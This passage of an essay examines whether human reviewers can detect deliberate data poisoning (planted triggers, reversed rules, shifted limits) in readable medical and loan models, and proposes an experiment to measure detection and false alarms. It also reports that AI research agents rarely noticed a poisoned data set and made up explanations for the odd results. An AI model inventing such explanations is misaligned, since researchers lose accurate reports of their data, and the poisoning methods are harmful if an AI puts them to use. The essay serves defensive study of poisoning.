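That line is easy to see because the list is short. The pneumonia model has 56 graphs, so a doctor who spends a minute on each needs about an hour. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model that predicts which patients will return to the hospital within 30 days. It has 4,456 terms, which would take 74 hours to read at the same pace. They examined only the six most important terms for each of three patients. They suggest sorting the terms of large models by importance, which is a sensible way to find accidental errors, but a trigger that affects almost no ordinary patient would rank near the bottom.

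Readers also have to know the subject. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, and none had one between 40 and 120. Someone who knows that a normal heart rate is about 60 to 100 will realize that zero meant "normal" or "not measured". Readers also need to know what the model is for. Caruana points out in a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, that the unedited pneumonia model is right for a health insurer predicting how many patients will die under their usual care. It is dangerous only when doctors use it to decide on that care.

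Even an expert will probably miss a fault that looks reasonable. The asthma graph contradicted something every doctor knows, but a loan officer would see nothing odd in a rule that refuses people for late payments instead of debts, which three flipped labels can produce. People are also good at explaining surprises away. The pneumonia graph for age has small jumps at 67 and 86, and Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. They may well be right, but the same explanations would have kept people from suspecting a jump that an attacker had planted. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), AI research agents also very rarely noticed that a data set was poisoned, and they often made up explanations for the surprising results.

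Readers should find manipulation easier to notice if they have something to compare the model with. A loan officer who has last year's list can see at once which limits have changed, just as Claude could compare a dose limit with the protocol. She still has to check whether new records justify the change, because limits also change without tampering.

### An experiment that seems to be missing

No published experiment seems to have had people inspect readable models for deliberate poisoning. To run one, researchers could train rule lists on clean and poisoned loan records and give each loan officer one list, without saying whether it is poisoned. The poisoned lists would contain a trigger, a reversed rule or a slightly shifted limit. The researchers would also vary the length of the list and whether the officer also gets last year's version. Another group would get a black box trained on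 the same records and a tool for querying it, because the experiment couldn't show that readability helps without this comparison.

The experiment would need only about 93 officers per group to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 50% from one of 30%. Each officer should judge a single list, because anyone who has just found a trigger will look for another.

The officers who get clean lists matter as much as those who get poisoned ones, because their answers are needed to measure false alarms. Suppose officers flag 80% of poisoned lists and 30% of clean ones. If one list in a hundred is poisoned, only about one flagged list in 38 is poisoned, and a bank that investigates every flagged list will soon stop doing so.
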